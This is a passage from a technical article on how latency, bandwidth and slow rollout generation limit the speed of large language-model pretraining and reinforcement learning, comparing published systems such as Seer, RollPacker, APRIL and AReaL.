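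As long as bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, is the bottleneck, adding chips still speeds up each update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilization falls roughly as the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times the chips would make an update 4.6 to 5.6 times as fast.

Latency is a harder limit. It is the minimum time an operation takes, no matter how little data it involves. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a floor of about 4.5 microseconds for one matrix multiplication on an A100, the H100's predecessor, and messages between chips also take microseconds. Once these delays make up most of an update, adding chips no longer makes it faster. Training was far from this point in 2024, when a single multiplication typically took 1 to 10 milliseconds.

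### The largest run that fits into three months

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulation to find where these costs start to matter. It describes a language model as a stack of large matrix multiplications and searches through the ways of dividing them over a cluster for the fastest. In slightly simplified form, it computes

time per update = network delays + exchange that cannot overlap + max(arithmetic, exchange that can overlap) / (1 − idle share)

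Multiplying the time per update by the number of updates gives the length of the run, which the simulation caps at three months. As models get larger, the simulation keeps training data at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per weight. The batch starts at about 4 million tokens for a run the size of GPT-3's (3 × 10²³ FLOP) and grows as the sixth root of compute. Depth increases with model size as in the Chinchilla experiments.

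For dense models trained on H100s, utilization stays level up to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and then declines. No number of chips can complete a run of more than about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in three months. These figures come from a summary by Epoch AI, the research institute where Erdil worked, and the paper's abstract rounds them to 10²⁸ and 10³¹.

Training runs somewhat above the lower threshold are expensive but possible. Epoch AI calls runs above it infeasible to do efficiently, and the threshold is the point in the simulation where utilization drops below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain. A developer somewhat past that point wastes a fifth of the hardware. Under the simulation's growth rules, a dense run at the threshold has about 13 trillion weights and a batch of 27 million tokens. Finishing its updates in three months allows about 0.8 seconds for each and requires at least 2.5 million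 H100s.

The estimates are probably somewhat high for the hardware they describe. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume chips never fail and tokens spread evenly over the experts, and they leave out part of the attention calculation, which lets tokens use information from one another.

### The latency limit

The upper threshold follows from a short calculation. Each layer contains about two matrix multiplications that must run one after the other, and an update passes through every layer twice, once forwards and once backwards. With enough chips to make the arithmetic itself negligible, the delays remain:

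shortest run = number of updates × number of layers × 4 × delay per multiplication

Epoch AI assumes 120 layers and 9 microseconds for each multiplication and the message that follows it. One update then takes at least 120 × 4 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds. About 1.8 billion updates fit in three months. At 4 million tokens each, they process 7.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model with about 365 trillion weights at the Chinchilla ratio. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, which gives 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, or 2 × 10³¹ after rounding.

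The formula also gives a minimum duration for runs of ordinary size. In a 120-layer model, Beam's 473,000 updates would take at least 34 minutes. The actual run took more than 900 times as long, so latency accounted for almost none of its length. Reaching the minimum would require very low chip utilization. Even if latency were the only constraint, a schedule that also kept the chips busy would take three times as long, about 13 milliseconds per update, and bandwidth usually becomes the bottleneck well before updates get that fast.

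### What moves the limits

In the latency formula, the compute of the largest possible run grows with the square of batch size and shrinks with the square of depth and of delay. With twice the batch, a three-month run can process twice the tokens and, at the Chinchilla ratio, train a model with twice the weights, which takes four times the compute. Halving the number of layers also quadruples the limit. Shortening the run from three months to six weeks cuts the limit to a quarter.

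Batch-size growth is the most influential assumption and one of the least certain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also tried a law from DeepSeek's researchers in which the batch grows roughly as the cube root of compute instead of the sixth root. This moved the point where utilization declines from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which they consider rather optimistic. Epoch AI used Zhang and colleagues' law, in which the batch grows with nearly the square root of the data, and got 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If the critical batch size instead levels off at 17 million tokens, as it did in the OLMo models, while depth keeps growing, the latency limit falls to several times 10³⁰ FLOP.

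Models with fewer, wider layers would help by removing consecutive steps and giving the chips larger matrices to share. But Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much quality a model loses when it has fewer layers than usual for its size. They based their rule for depth on the models the Chinchilla researchers built, and nobody had tested whether those shapes were the best ones. Epoch AI considers larger batches a more plausible solution.

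The simulation compares an ordinary H100 cluster with several hypothetical ones. In the ordinary cluster, NVLink, Nvidia's fastest connection, joins chips in groups of eight, and a slower network joins the groups.

| H100 cluster | Utilization declines above, dense models (FLOP) | Same, mixture-of-experts models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
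| NVLink between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

Neither improvement helps much alone, because the other bottleneck soon becomes the limit. Delays are also the hardest part to improve. Epoch AI found that delays had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think technology like today's could cut them by perhaps tenfold at most, since that would bring the time chips need to communicate close to the time a chip needs to read its own memory.

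Training practice has since departed from the 2024 assumptions in two ways that have opposite effects on the latency limit. Trinity Large trained on about 1,300 tokens for each weight it uses per token, rather than the assumed 20. Such a run uses much less compute per update, which would lower the limit to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at a batch of 4 million tokens. But Trinity Large's batch grew to 134 million tokens, which raises the limit by a factor of more than 1,000, to about 3 × 10³² FLOP. If batches that large don't waste much data, the latency limit is higher than it appeared in 2024.

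### Where the largest runs stand

Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025 and for a time the largest known run, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The highest estimate is now about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to a December 2026 note from Our World in Data, which draws on Epoch AI's database. These estimates cover fine-tuning as well as pretraining, as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains, so pretraining alone used less. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest.

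GPT-6 Astra's total training compute is about one twentieth of the lower threshold, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and one twenty-thousandth of the upper one, 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest run would cross the lower threshold in late 2028, about a year later than Epoch AI expected in 2024, and the upper one in the early 2030s.

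The hardware could be available sooner. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, projected that by the end of 2027 a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin would be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-scale runs every month. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the site would be able to perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months.

Not every leading developer is heading there at the same pace. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, who led the 2018 batch-size study and is now at Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. One reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

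Chips have also changed since the simulation. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems connect groups of 72 chips by NVLink, up from eight, and Reflection used GB300 systems for Beam. Chips within a group can share a layer at full speed, so larger groups raise the lower threshold. In the simulation, connecting every H100 by NVLink raised that threshold twentyfold for dense models, and groups of 72 should get part of that gain.

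Faster arithmetic lowers the threshold at which communication limits training. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's bandwidth formula, this threshold rises with the fourth power of network speed and falls with the fourth power of arithmetic speed, as long as the weights sit in a chip's main memory. That is why the H100's threshold for dense models is slightly lower than the A100's, at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP against 3 × 10²⁸. The H100's arithmetic is about three times as fast, but its network is only twice as fast. A new generation of chips therefore shortens updates at today's scale but can still reach its communication limit at a smaller amount of training compute, unless the network speeds up enough too.

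### Training across several sites

A cluster that outgrows its building or power supply can expand to another site, but distance adds delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre per millisecond, so a message to a site 1,000 kilometres away takes 5 milliseconds, longer than the 4.3-millisecond minimum for an entire update. This makes splitting individual layers between distant sites impractical. Data parallelism works much better because the sites exchange gradients only once per update, and a few tens of milliseconds add little to a 4-second update.

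Bandwidth is the more serious requirement. Beam has 501 billion weights, so at two bytes per gradient, each site would receive up to 2 terabytes of data per update in an all-reduce. If the exchange could take the full 4 seconds, each site would need a connection of about 4 terabits per second. Faster updates would need proportionally more bandwidth.

Developers have shown that training across multiple sites can work. Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra across multiple data centers, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights at two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart and kept over 96 percent of the speed of a single site, though that figure comes second-hand from Aigazine. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a much larger 10-gigawatt run, over 23 sites on 4,800 kilometres of fibre, would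 be technically feasible.

All of these designs give a run more chips without lowering the minimum time for an update. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo methods instead let each site make many updates to its own copy of the model before the sites combine their changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a version that needs less bandwidth between distant data centers and tolerates hardware failures better. Sites no longer wait for each other at every update, but their copies diverge between synchronizations, so a thousand updates at each of ten sites aren't equivalent to ten thousand consecutive updates.

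## Reinforcement learning: why each update waits for generated text

Beam's pretraining made an update about every 4 seconds. Updates in reinforcement learning take far longer, because the model must first generate the text it learns from. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for Kimi-K2, Moonshot AI's model with about a trillion weights. On math problems with 256 chips, one round of generating rollouts and learning from them took nearly four hours, and generation accounted for 87 percent of that time.

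### The steps of one round

A synchronous round starts with a batch of prompts and a fixed set of weights. The chips first process each prompt's tokens all at once, a step called prefill. They then generate each rollout one token at a time, which is called decoding. Most developers use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) or a variant, which typically generates 8 to 16 rollouts per prompt. Each of the Kimi-K2 rounds had 6,400 rollouts, eight for each of 800 problems.

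When a task involves tools, the model alternates between generating text and waiting for results. *Part II* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle in ROLL Flash, an RL system from Alibaba. A program called the environment sets up the task and waits for the model's action, such as a command to run. It carries out the action and returns the result to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. While a test suite runs, for example, the chips can work on other rollouts, but the rollout that needs the test results has to wait.

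Next comes scoring. GRPO compares each score with those of the other rollouts for the same prompt:

advantage = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, the successes get an advantage of 1.73 and the failures −0.58. The negative values make the choices in the failed attempts less likely. Every score affects the average, so no advantage is final until the slowest attempt has finished.

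The training chips then compute the update from the finished rollouts, which they can process in parallel. Finally, the trainer sends the new weights to the chips that generate text. Kimi-K2's weights take up a terabyte, and distributing them took about 3 percent of the round, or roughly 7 minutes.

### The minimum time for a round

These dependencies set a floor:

shortest round = longest rollout in tokens × time per token + its tool and environment time + scoring + training + weight transfer

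Strictly, the update waits for the slowest rollout, which may have fewer tokens than another but spend longer waiting for tools. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar formula, with a term for prefill but no separate term for tools. It also reports round times on two sizes of cluster, which directly tests how much extra chips help.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model with 32 billion weights, on math problems. Each round had 8,192 rollouts. The average rollout was 2,400 tokens long, but the longest reached 30,000. The training ran on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips.

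| | 64 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 14.9 minutes | 14.8 minutes |
| Everything else | 8.0 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Whole round | 22.9 minutes | 20.2 minutes |

Doubling the chips made the round only 1.13 times as fast. Nearly all of the time saved came from training and related work. If generation can't take less than 14.9 minutes, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up over the 64-chip cluster to 1.54 times, however many chips the developer adds.

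If the longest rollout in these measurements ran for the whole 14.8 minutes, the model generated its 30,000 tokens at about 34 per second, or one every 30 milliseconds. The true speed was somewhat higher if that rollout started late or the 14.8 minutes include other overheads.

### Why extra chips barely speed up the longest rollout

To generate a token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory. They do very little arithmetic with each weight, so reading takes longer than calculating. The weights of Qwen2-VL-72B, another model in Qin and colleagues' tests, take up 146 gigabytes. The chips must read all 146 gigabytes to produce one token for a single rollout, but if they work on a hundred rollouts together, the same read produces a token for each.

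Developers usually run more copies of the model on the extra chips, with each copy generating a share of the rollouts. The longest rollout still runs on one copy, so adding copies doesn't speed it up.

Splitting a single copy of the model over more chips helps up to a point, because each chip then has fewer weights to read. But generating a single token involves so little other work that communication between chips soon takes up most of the time. Each copy of Kimi-K2 was already spread over 32 chips. Qin and colleagues note that giving idle machines to the last few rollouts often helps little and can slow them down.

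Serving more rollouts on each chip raises throughput but slows each rollout. At each step, the chips read the weights once to generate the next token of every rollout, but they must also read each rollout's own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all its earlier tokens. The cache of one long rollout can grow from a few hundred megabytes to tens of gigabytes. With enough rollouts in progress, arithmetic also becomes a bottleneck and slows each token further.

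Chips can also run out of memory for these caches. The system then pauses some rollouts, discards their caches and recomputes them later. Qin and colleagues counted 13,686 of these interruptions in one round of 9,600 rollouts with Qwen2-VL-72B on 128 chips. The last 5 percent of rollouts to finish were mostly long ones, but they also started late, on average 42 percent of the way through generation. Much of their delay came from waiting for a free place, and more chips or better scheduling can shorten that wait.

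Lu and colleagues proved a bound that separates queueing from the length of the longest rollout. Suppose the system has a fixed number of slots, each of which handles one rollout at a time and starts another as soon as it finishes. Then

generation time ≤ (rollouts / slots) × average time per rollout + longest time for one rollout

All the slots are busy until the last rollout starts, so it starts no later than the combined running time of all the rollouts divided by the number of slots. It then runs for at most as long as the longest rollout. For example, if 1,000 rollouts average 2 minutes each and the longest takes 20 minutes, generation with 100 slots takes at most 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. With 1,000 slots the limit is 2 + 20 = 22 minutes. Ten times the capacity makes generation less than twice as fast, because the longest rollout still takes 20 minutes however many slots there are.

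Lu and colleagues tested how throughput grows with the number of chips by training two versions of Qwen3-8B on math problems with 16 to 128 chips. One version wrote about 2,000 tokens per rollout on average and the other about 11,000, with a limit of about 32,000 for both. With the shorter rollouts, the throughput of synchronous training levelled off as they added chips, because each chip had fewer rollouts to work on and more chips sat idle while the longest rollouts finished.

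An asynchronous version, in which training doesn't wait for the slowest rollouts, had more than twice the throughput of the plain synchronous one on 128 chips, for both versions of the model. With the longer rollouts, using eight times as many chips raised its throughput 7.6-fold. Synchronous training therefore left much of the chips' capacity unused. The asynchronous version doesn't generate a long rollout any faster, but the other rollouts no longer have to wait for it.

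### How much of the time goes to generation

Published estimates of generation's share of training time range from about 50 percent to over 90 percent, but some are general figures taken from earlier work. Hu and colleagues give 50 to 80 percent as the usual range, citing other papers. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites the figure of over 90 percent from the developers of OpenRLHF, an open-source RL framework. The experiments in *APRIL* used models with 4 and 8 billion weights on a single machine with eight chips, and they measured the speed of generation but not its share of the round. The next table gives shares that researchers measured on their own systems.

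| Measured by | Model and tasks | H800 chips | Average rollout (tokens) | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Moonlight, math | 32 | 22,386 | 84% |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-72B, reasoning about text and images | 128 | 7,615 | 63% |
| Qin and colleagues | Kimi-K2, math | 256 | 38,959 | 87% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, math | 64 | 2,400 | 65% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, math | 128 | 2,400 | 73% |

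Rollout length explains much of the variation in Qin and colleagues' results, where the longest average rollouts go with the largest share. It doesn't explain why Hu and colleagues got 65 percent with rollouts averaging only 2,400 tokens. Their longest rollout was more than 12 times the average, so most chips were nearly idle for much of the generation phase. For Kimi-K2, the longest permitted rollout was only 2.5 times the average.

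Generation's share of the time also depends on cluster size, because adding chips shortens training more than generation. This is why the share rose from 65 to 73 percent with the same model and tasks. What counts as training also varies. Lu and colleagues, for example, include extra passes through older copies of the model, which some methods need for comparison. More work of this kind lowers generation's share without making generation faster.

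A round can spend most of its time on generation without being mostly sequential. In the Kimi-K2 rounds, generation took 12,202 seconds on average, but only the last 3,144 went solely to the slowest tenth of the rollouts. Before that, there was plenty of work to divide, so more chips would probably have helped. With Qwen2-VL-72B, waiting for the slowest tenth took 2,301 of 3,957 seconds, more than half of the phase, even though its generation share was the lowest of the three models. The generation share is therefore a poor estimate of the sequential share when applying Amdahl's law to RL. Timing the same job on two cluster sizes, as Hu and colleagues did, gives a much better one.

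### What the floor means for a whole run

Over thousands of updates, these waits add up. The next table shows the total wait for a run of 7,400 updates, a number from ScaleRL, a study of how RL improves with compute. It assumes that every update needs new rollouts and that the longest rollout is the same length each time. One column uses 34 tokens per second, from Hu and colleagues' measurements, and another uses 100 to allow for faster hardware and software. The times assume unlimited chips and cover only generation, not tool use, scoring or training.

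| Longest rollout (tokens) | Wait per update at 34 tokens per second | All 7,400 updates at 34 tokens per second | All 7,400 updates at 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8 minutes | 40 days | 14 days |
| 100,000 | 49 minutes | 250 days | 86 days |
| 1 million | 8.2 hours | 2,500 days | 860 days |

Training on 16,000-token rollouts fits into a normal development schedule, but synchronous training on million-token rollouts would take nearly seven years at the measured speed. Finishing the million-token run in 90 days would require generating about 950 tokens per second within a single rollout, 28 times the speed in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

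The generation speed is the least certain input because it comes from one dense model on H800s, and other models and newer chips will differ. If any Kimi-K2 rollout took the whole phase to reach the limit of 98,304 tokens, it generated 8 tokens per second, which is slower than the speed used here.

The wait also depends heavily on the assumption that every update needs new rollouts. Hu and colleagues divided each round's rollouts into 16 portions and made one update with each. At that rate, 7,400 updates need only about 460 rounds, and the wait for 16,000-token rollouts falls from 40 days to two and a half. However, the sixteenth update uses rollouts from weights that are 15 updates old, and each update learns from only a sixteenth of the round's rollouts. Asynchronous training also avoids much of the wait by accepting older rollouts.

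### Can many short attempts replace a long one?

The wait would matter less if many short attempts at a task, made in parallel, could replace one long attempt. The Serial Scaling Hypothesis, which Liu and colleagues first set out in July 2025, holds that for many important problems they can't. Some of the supporting results are proved, others depend on unproved assumptions, and the hypothesis's application to real tasks is largely conjecture.

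Liu and colleagues define serial problems using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates a signal passes through in a row, so it measures sequential steps, while its width measures how much happens at once. A problem is parallel if circuits can solve it with a gate count that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size and a depth that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size's logarithm. For an input of a million bits, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so a depth equal to its square would be about 400 steps. Complexity theorists call this class of problems TC, and Liu and colleagues call every problem outside it inherently serial.

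Working out the output of a given circuit for a given input is a good candidate for a serial problem. Going through the gates in order is easy, but nobody knows a general way to skip ahead. Theorists have proved that if this problem had a shallow solution, so would every problem in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input size. Some very simple systems are just as hard to shortcut, such as Rule 110, in which a row of cells changes step by step according to eight rules.

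No one has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC. If none does, every problem in P has a shallow solution and the distinction between serial and parallel problems disappears. Most specialists think this very unlikely, but confident beliefs in this field have been wrong before. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues' extreme confidence that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that this exponent, which describes how the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size, is 9/4.

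Researchers have proved that if a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision answers in one pass, it can solve only problems in TC⁰, the part of TC that constant-depth circuits can solve. Writing out intermediate reasoning, known as chain of thought, removes this limit because each new token adds another pass through the layers. With enough tokens, a transformer can solve any problem in P.

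In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) used these results to compare one long chain with many short ones. In their task, the model gets a list of connections between points and must decide which of two targets can be reached from a starting point. They proved that one chain whose length grows as a fixed power of the number of points can always solve the task. A majority vote over chains of constant length does little better than chance, even if the number of chains also grows as a power of the number of points. Counting votes takes only a shallow circuit, so short chains combined by a vote still can't solve problems outside TC⁰. The proof assumes that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem a computer can solve with logarithmic memory, which is also unproved.

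That theorem covers only chains of constant length, and real rollouts are longer. For longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues used a simplified model of reasoning in which each step looks up the neighbours of a point already reached. They designed graphs with a series of junctions, each with a short and a long route to the next. Within this model, shortening a chain that is long enough by a little over a quarter reduces the chance of success from nearly certain to barely above half. The number of short attempts needed to make up for this grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Real transformers may not reason this way, but in the team's experiments with small trained transformers and a 32-billion-weight reasoning model, slightly shorter chains similarly needed many more attempts to reach the same accuracy.

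Finding a path is not an inherently serial problem by Liu and colleagues' definition, since circuits of modest depth can solve it. One kind of model may need a long written chain to solve a problem that a different design could solve in fewer steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares models that write out their reasoning with models that pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly without writing tokens. Under standard complexity assumptions, the second kind can solve some parallel problems in far fewer iterations. The number of tokens in today's rollouts is therefore not a lower limit on the steps a task needs.

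Liu and colleagues make a more direct argument about RL. Scoring a sequence of actions accurately requires computing the state each action leads to, and in general the only way to do that is to go through the actions in order. Running many sequences in parallel reduces the noise in the estimate but doesn't shorten any one of them. A system could instead guess complete sequences and check all their steps at once, but if each step has two possible outcomes, a sequence of 100 steps has about 10³⁰ possibilities. Assuming that P is larger than TC, they also prove that for some decision problems, finding even an approximately optimal choice is inherently serial. They constructed those problems for the proof, so the theorem doesn't show how common such problems are in practice.

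Liu and colleagues conjecture that answering math questions is inherently serial, since a word problem can be drawn as a graph of calculations, much like a circuit. They also cite *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025), which compared longer reasoning with majority voting at the same total number of tokens. Longer reasoning was almost always better, although voting still improved some models' scores by more than 10 percent. These results support the conjecture for the models tested, but a better way of combining short attempts than voting might narrow the gap.

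Even if the hypothesis is true, it gives no estimate of how long a rollout has to be. It describes how the number of steps grows with problem size in the worst case, so a developer can't use it to predict whether fixing a particular software bug takes 16,000 tokens or a million. Liu and colleagues also accept that approximate answers from a parallel method may be good enough. The rollout lengths a model actually produces are a better guide for planning a run, though they can change during training. When Mirtaheri and colleagues trained transformers on the path task with RL, the chains gradually grew longer, so the wait measured in the first few updates may underestimate the wait later in the run.

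## Ways to shorten the wait in reinforcement learning

A synchronous round can't end until its slowest rollout does, which is why doubling the chips made a round only 1.13 times as fast in the test by Hu and colleagues. Some developers compute each update only from rollouts generated by the current weights, and try to reduce the time that chips sit idle and rollouts wait in a queue. Others allow rollouts from older weights, which can save more time, but the model may learn less from each update.

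Published speed-ups are hard to compare because some papers report tokens generated per second, others report the length of a round, and only a few report how long a model takes to reach a given score. Most papers use veRL, a popular open-source synchronous system, as the baseline.

### Grouping slow prompts together

A few prompts with long responses usually delay the whole batch. *RollPacker*, by Gao, Zhao and colleagues, reports workloads in which the longest response was 25 to 32 times as long as the median. Their system, also called RollPacker, sets these prompts aside and runs them together, which they call tail batching.

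In RollPacker's tests, an ordinary round needs eight attempts at each of 128 prompts. RollPacker starts 25 percent more of both, or 160 prompts with ten attempts each. It keeps the first 128 prompts to collect eight finished attempts, abandons all other attempts and puts the 32 slower prompts in a queue. After four short rounds, the queue holds 128 prompts, which then get a long round with no extra attempts and no early stopping. The extra attempts in the short rounds add little time because generation is limited mainly by reading the model's weights, but they use more memory.

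The longest response in a short round was up to 8.9 times shorter than usual. But every fifth round is still long, so tail batching can't make generation more than about five times as fast on average. Gao and colleagues measured a speedup of up to 3.9 times.

Whole rounds ran 2.03 times as fast as veRL's for a model with 7 billion weights on 16 chips, 2.22 times as fast for 14 billion on 32 chips, and 2.56 times as fast for 32 billion on 64 chips. Tail batching alone gave speedups of 1.30, 1.48 and 2.21 times, so it helped most in the largest model's runs, which also allowed the longest responses. For the smallest model, most of the remaining gain came from scoring finished rollouts while others were still running, and from stopping code tests that ran much longer than any correct answer had needed.

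In a separate test with 128 chips, RollPacker processed about 2.2 times as many rollouts per second as veRL. When RollPacker went from 32 to 128 chips, the batch grew fourfold but throughput rose only about 2.2-fold, so each round took nearly twice as long.

RollPacker's validation scores stayed close to veRL's over 80 rounds. The system generates every rollout with the current weights and never drops a prompt permanently. In short rounds, however, it discards the two slowest of ten attempts at each prompt, so the model learns from fewer of its longer answers. Qin and colleagues don't regard the method as strictly synchronous, because it defers some prompts to later rounds.

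### Starting long rollouts early

Moonshot's Seer system changes where and when rollouts run, but not which rollouts an update uses. It is designed to reduce the queueing that Qin and colleagues measured.

Attempts at the same prompt tend to have similar lengths, so Seer first runs one attempt at each prompt as a probe. Probes still running after the short ones finish show which prompts are likely to need long answers. The scheduler then prioritizes the other attempts at these prompts so that they start early.

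Seer also cuts each rollout into chunks and can move it to less busy chips between chunks. Moving a rollout would normally mean recomputing the key-value cache for all the earlier tokens. Seer avoids most of that work by keeping the caches in a pool that all the machines share. The next table shows how much each part of the system raised generation throughput over the baseline, and how much the full system cut the time spent solely on the slowest tenth of rollouts.

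| Model | Chunks | Chunks and early starts | Both, with speculative decoding | Cut in time for slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight | 1.41× | 1.47× | 1.90× | 84% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 1.42× | 1.56× | 2.04× | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.16× | 1.27× | 1.53× | 72% |

The whole round speeds up less than generation does, because training and weight transfer take as long as before. Kimi-K2's generation time fell from 12,202 to 8,267 seconds on average, which would make the round about 1.4 times as fast. For Qwen2-VL-72B, generation took 63 percent of the round, so doubling generation speed makes the round about 1.5 times as fast.

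Better scheduling can do little more to shorten the wait. On Qwen2-VL-72B, Seer's scheduler reached 96 percent of the throughput of a scheduler given every rollout's length in advance.

### Speculative decoding

Scheduling can start a long rollout sooner, while speculative decoding generates it faster. A faster method drafts the next few tokens, and the model checks them all in one pass, much as it processes a prompt. The model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own. When few rollouts are in progress, a pass takes about the same time whether it checks one token or several, because the chips read the same weights either way. With a suitable acceptance rule, the output has the same probability distribution as ordinary generation, so updates can stay synchronous.

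If the model accepts each drafted token with probability α and each draft has γ tokens, then

average tokens per pass = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

With drafts of three tokens, an acceptance rate of 50 percent gives 1.9 tokens per pass and a rate of 80 percent gives 3.0.

In RL, the model changes with every update, so a separate drafting model gradually stops matching it. Early in a round, hundreds of rollouts also share each pass, so checking drafts uses arithmetic capacity that the rollouts need. Seer takes its drafts from other attempts at the same prompt, which often contain the same phrases and calculations. It adjusts draft length to the number of rollouts in progress, so drafts can be longest at the end of the round, when most of the chips' arithmetic capacity would otherwise go unused.

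In a simulation by Qin and colleagues, drafts based only on a rollout's own earlier text gave 1.70 tokens per pass. Also using text from 15 other attempts at the same prompt raised this to 2.53. In real rounds, the three models averaged 1.8 to 2.2 tokens per pass, and throughput rose by 25 to 38 percent. Qin and colleagues also tried a 7-billion-weight drafting model for Qwen2-VL-72B. It gave slightly more tokens per pass than Seer's method, but took so long to run that throughput rose only 6 percent.

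Generating two tokens per pass can nearly halve the minimum time for a rollout, which none of the scheduling methods can do. This is still far short of the 28-fold speed-up needed to fit synchronous training on million-token rollouts into 90 days.

### Stopping and resuming unfinished rollouts

Zhou and colleagues' APRIL keeps the text of the rollouts it abandons, whereas RollPacker throws it away. To get 256 finished rollouts, APRIL starts 512, stops once 256 are done and stores the unfinished ones. It resumes these first in the next round, using the updated weights. A long rollout can therefore contain text from several versions of the model.

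In 12 comparisons on eight chips, APRIL raised generation throughput by 8.5 to 49.5 percent, with an average of 22.5 percent. About 40 percent of the tokens in a typical step came from rollouts that APRIL had carried over. No rollout needed more than five versions of the model.

Accuracy on a math test rose by an average of 2.1 percentage points. Two comparisons, with gains of 8.2 and 12.8 points, account for most of that gain, and the other ten average 0.4. Zhou and colleagues also report that in several baseline runs, responses suddenly grew to the length limit late in training and scores fell. Part of the average gain may therefore come from these baseline failures.

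Qin and colleagues got a worse result when they tested this approach on Moonlight for 100 rounds. After about 50 rounds, its scores fell below those of both veRL and Seer and stayed there. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of long rollouts, since short ones finish first and fill the batch. On Qwen2-VL-72B, Seer also had 43 percent higher throughput than this approach, partly because the approach starts twice as many rollouts, which made the memory shortage worse.

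### Generating and training at the same time

APRIL still alternates between generation and training. AReaL (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) runs the two continuously on separate chips, with three-quarters of the chips generating. The trainer makes an update whenever it has enough finished rollouts. The generators then load the new weights, rebuild the caches of their unfinished rollouts and continue them.

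The price is staleness, the number of updates by which the weights that produced a rollout lag behind the weights in training. AReaL controls it by limiting how far generation can run ahead. If B is the number of rollouts per training step, i the number of steps so far and η the staleness limit, the system starts a new rollout only if the total number started stays at or below

B × (i + η + 1)

For example, with 512 rollouts per step and a limit of 4, the system can have started at most 7,680 rollouts by the time it completes ten steps.

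The next table gives training times for the same number of steps. The first two models trained on math and the other two on code.

| Model size (weights) | Chips | veRL (hours) | AReaL, synchronous (hours) | AReaL, asynchronous (hours) | Score, synchronous and asynchronous AReaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 33.6 | 41.0 | 14.8 | 42.0, 42.2 |
| 7 billion | 192 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 25.4 | 63.0, 63.1 |
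| 14 billion | 256 | 44.4 | 48.8 | 21.9 | 56.7, 58.1 |
| 32 billion | 384 | 46.4 | 51.1 | 31.1 | 61.2, 61.0 |

AReaL's headline speed-up of 2.77 times was measured on the smallest model against AReaL's own synchronous version, which is slower than veRL. AReaL is 2.3 times as fast as veRL on the smallest model and 1.5 times as fast on the largest. Asynchronous training did not lower the scores, but that result depends on a correction for staleness.

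### Correcting for staleness

The standard RL gradient is derived for rollouts from the current model. If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current model gives it 0.1, the token appears twice as often in the old rollouts as it would in new ones. Multiplying the token's contribution to the gradient by an importance weight, which is the new probability divided by the old one (here 0.5), removes this bias on average. As the two versions of the model drift apart, some importance weights become very large, and a few tokens can dominate the update.

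PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm that AReaL adapts, limits this by clipping the ratio. Once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, the token gives no further reward for moving in that direction. In ordinary PPO the band is centred on the model that wrote the rollout. If that model is old, clipping holds the new one close to weights it has already improved on. Fu and colleagues therefore use a variant that separates the two jobs:

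token's contribution = w × min(r × A, clip(r) × A)

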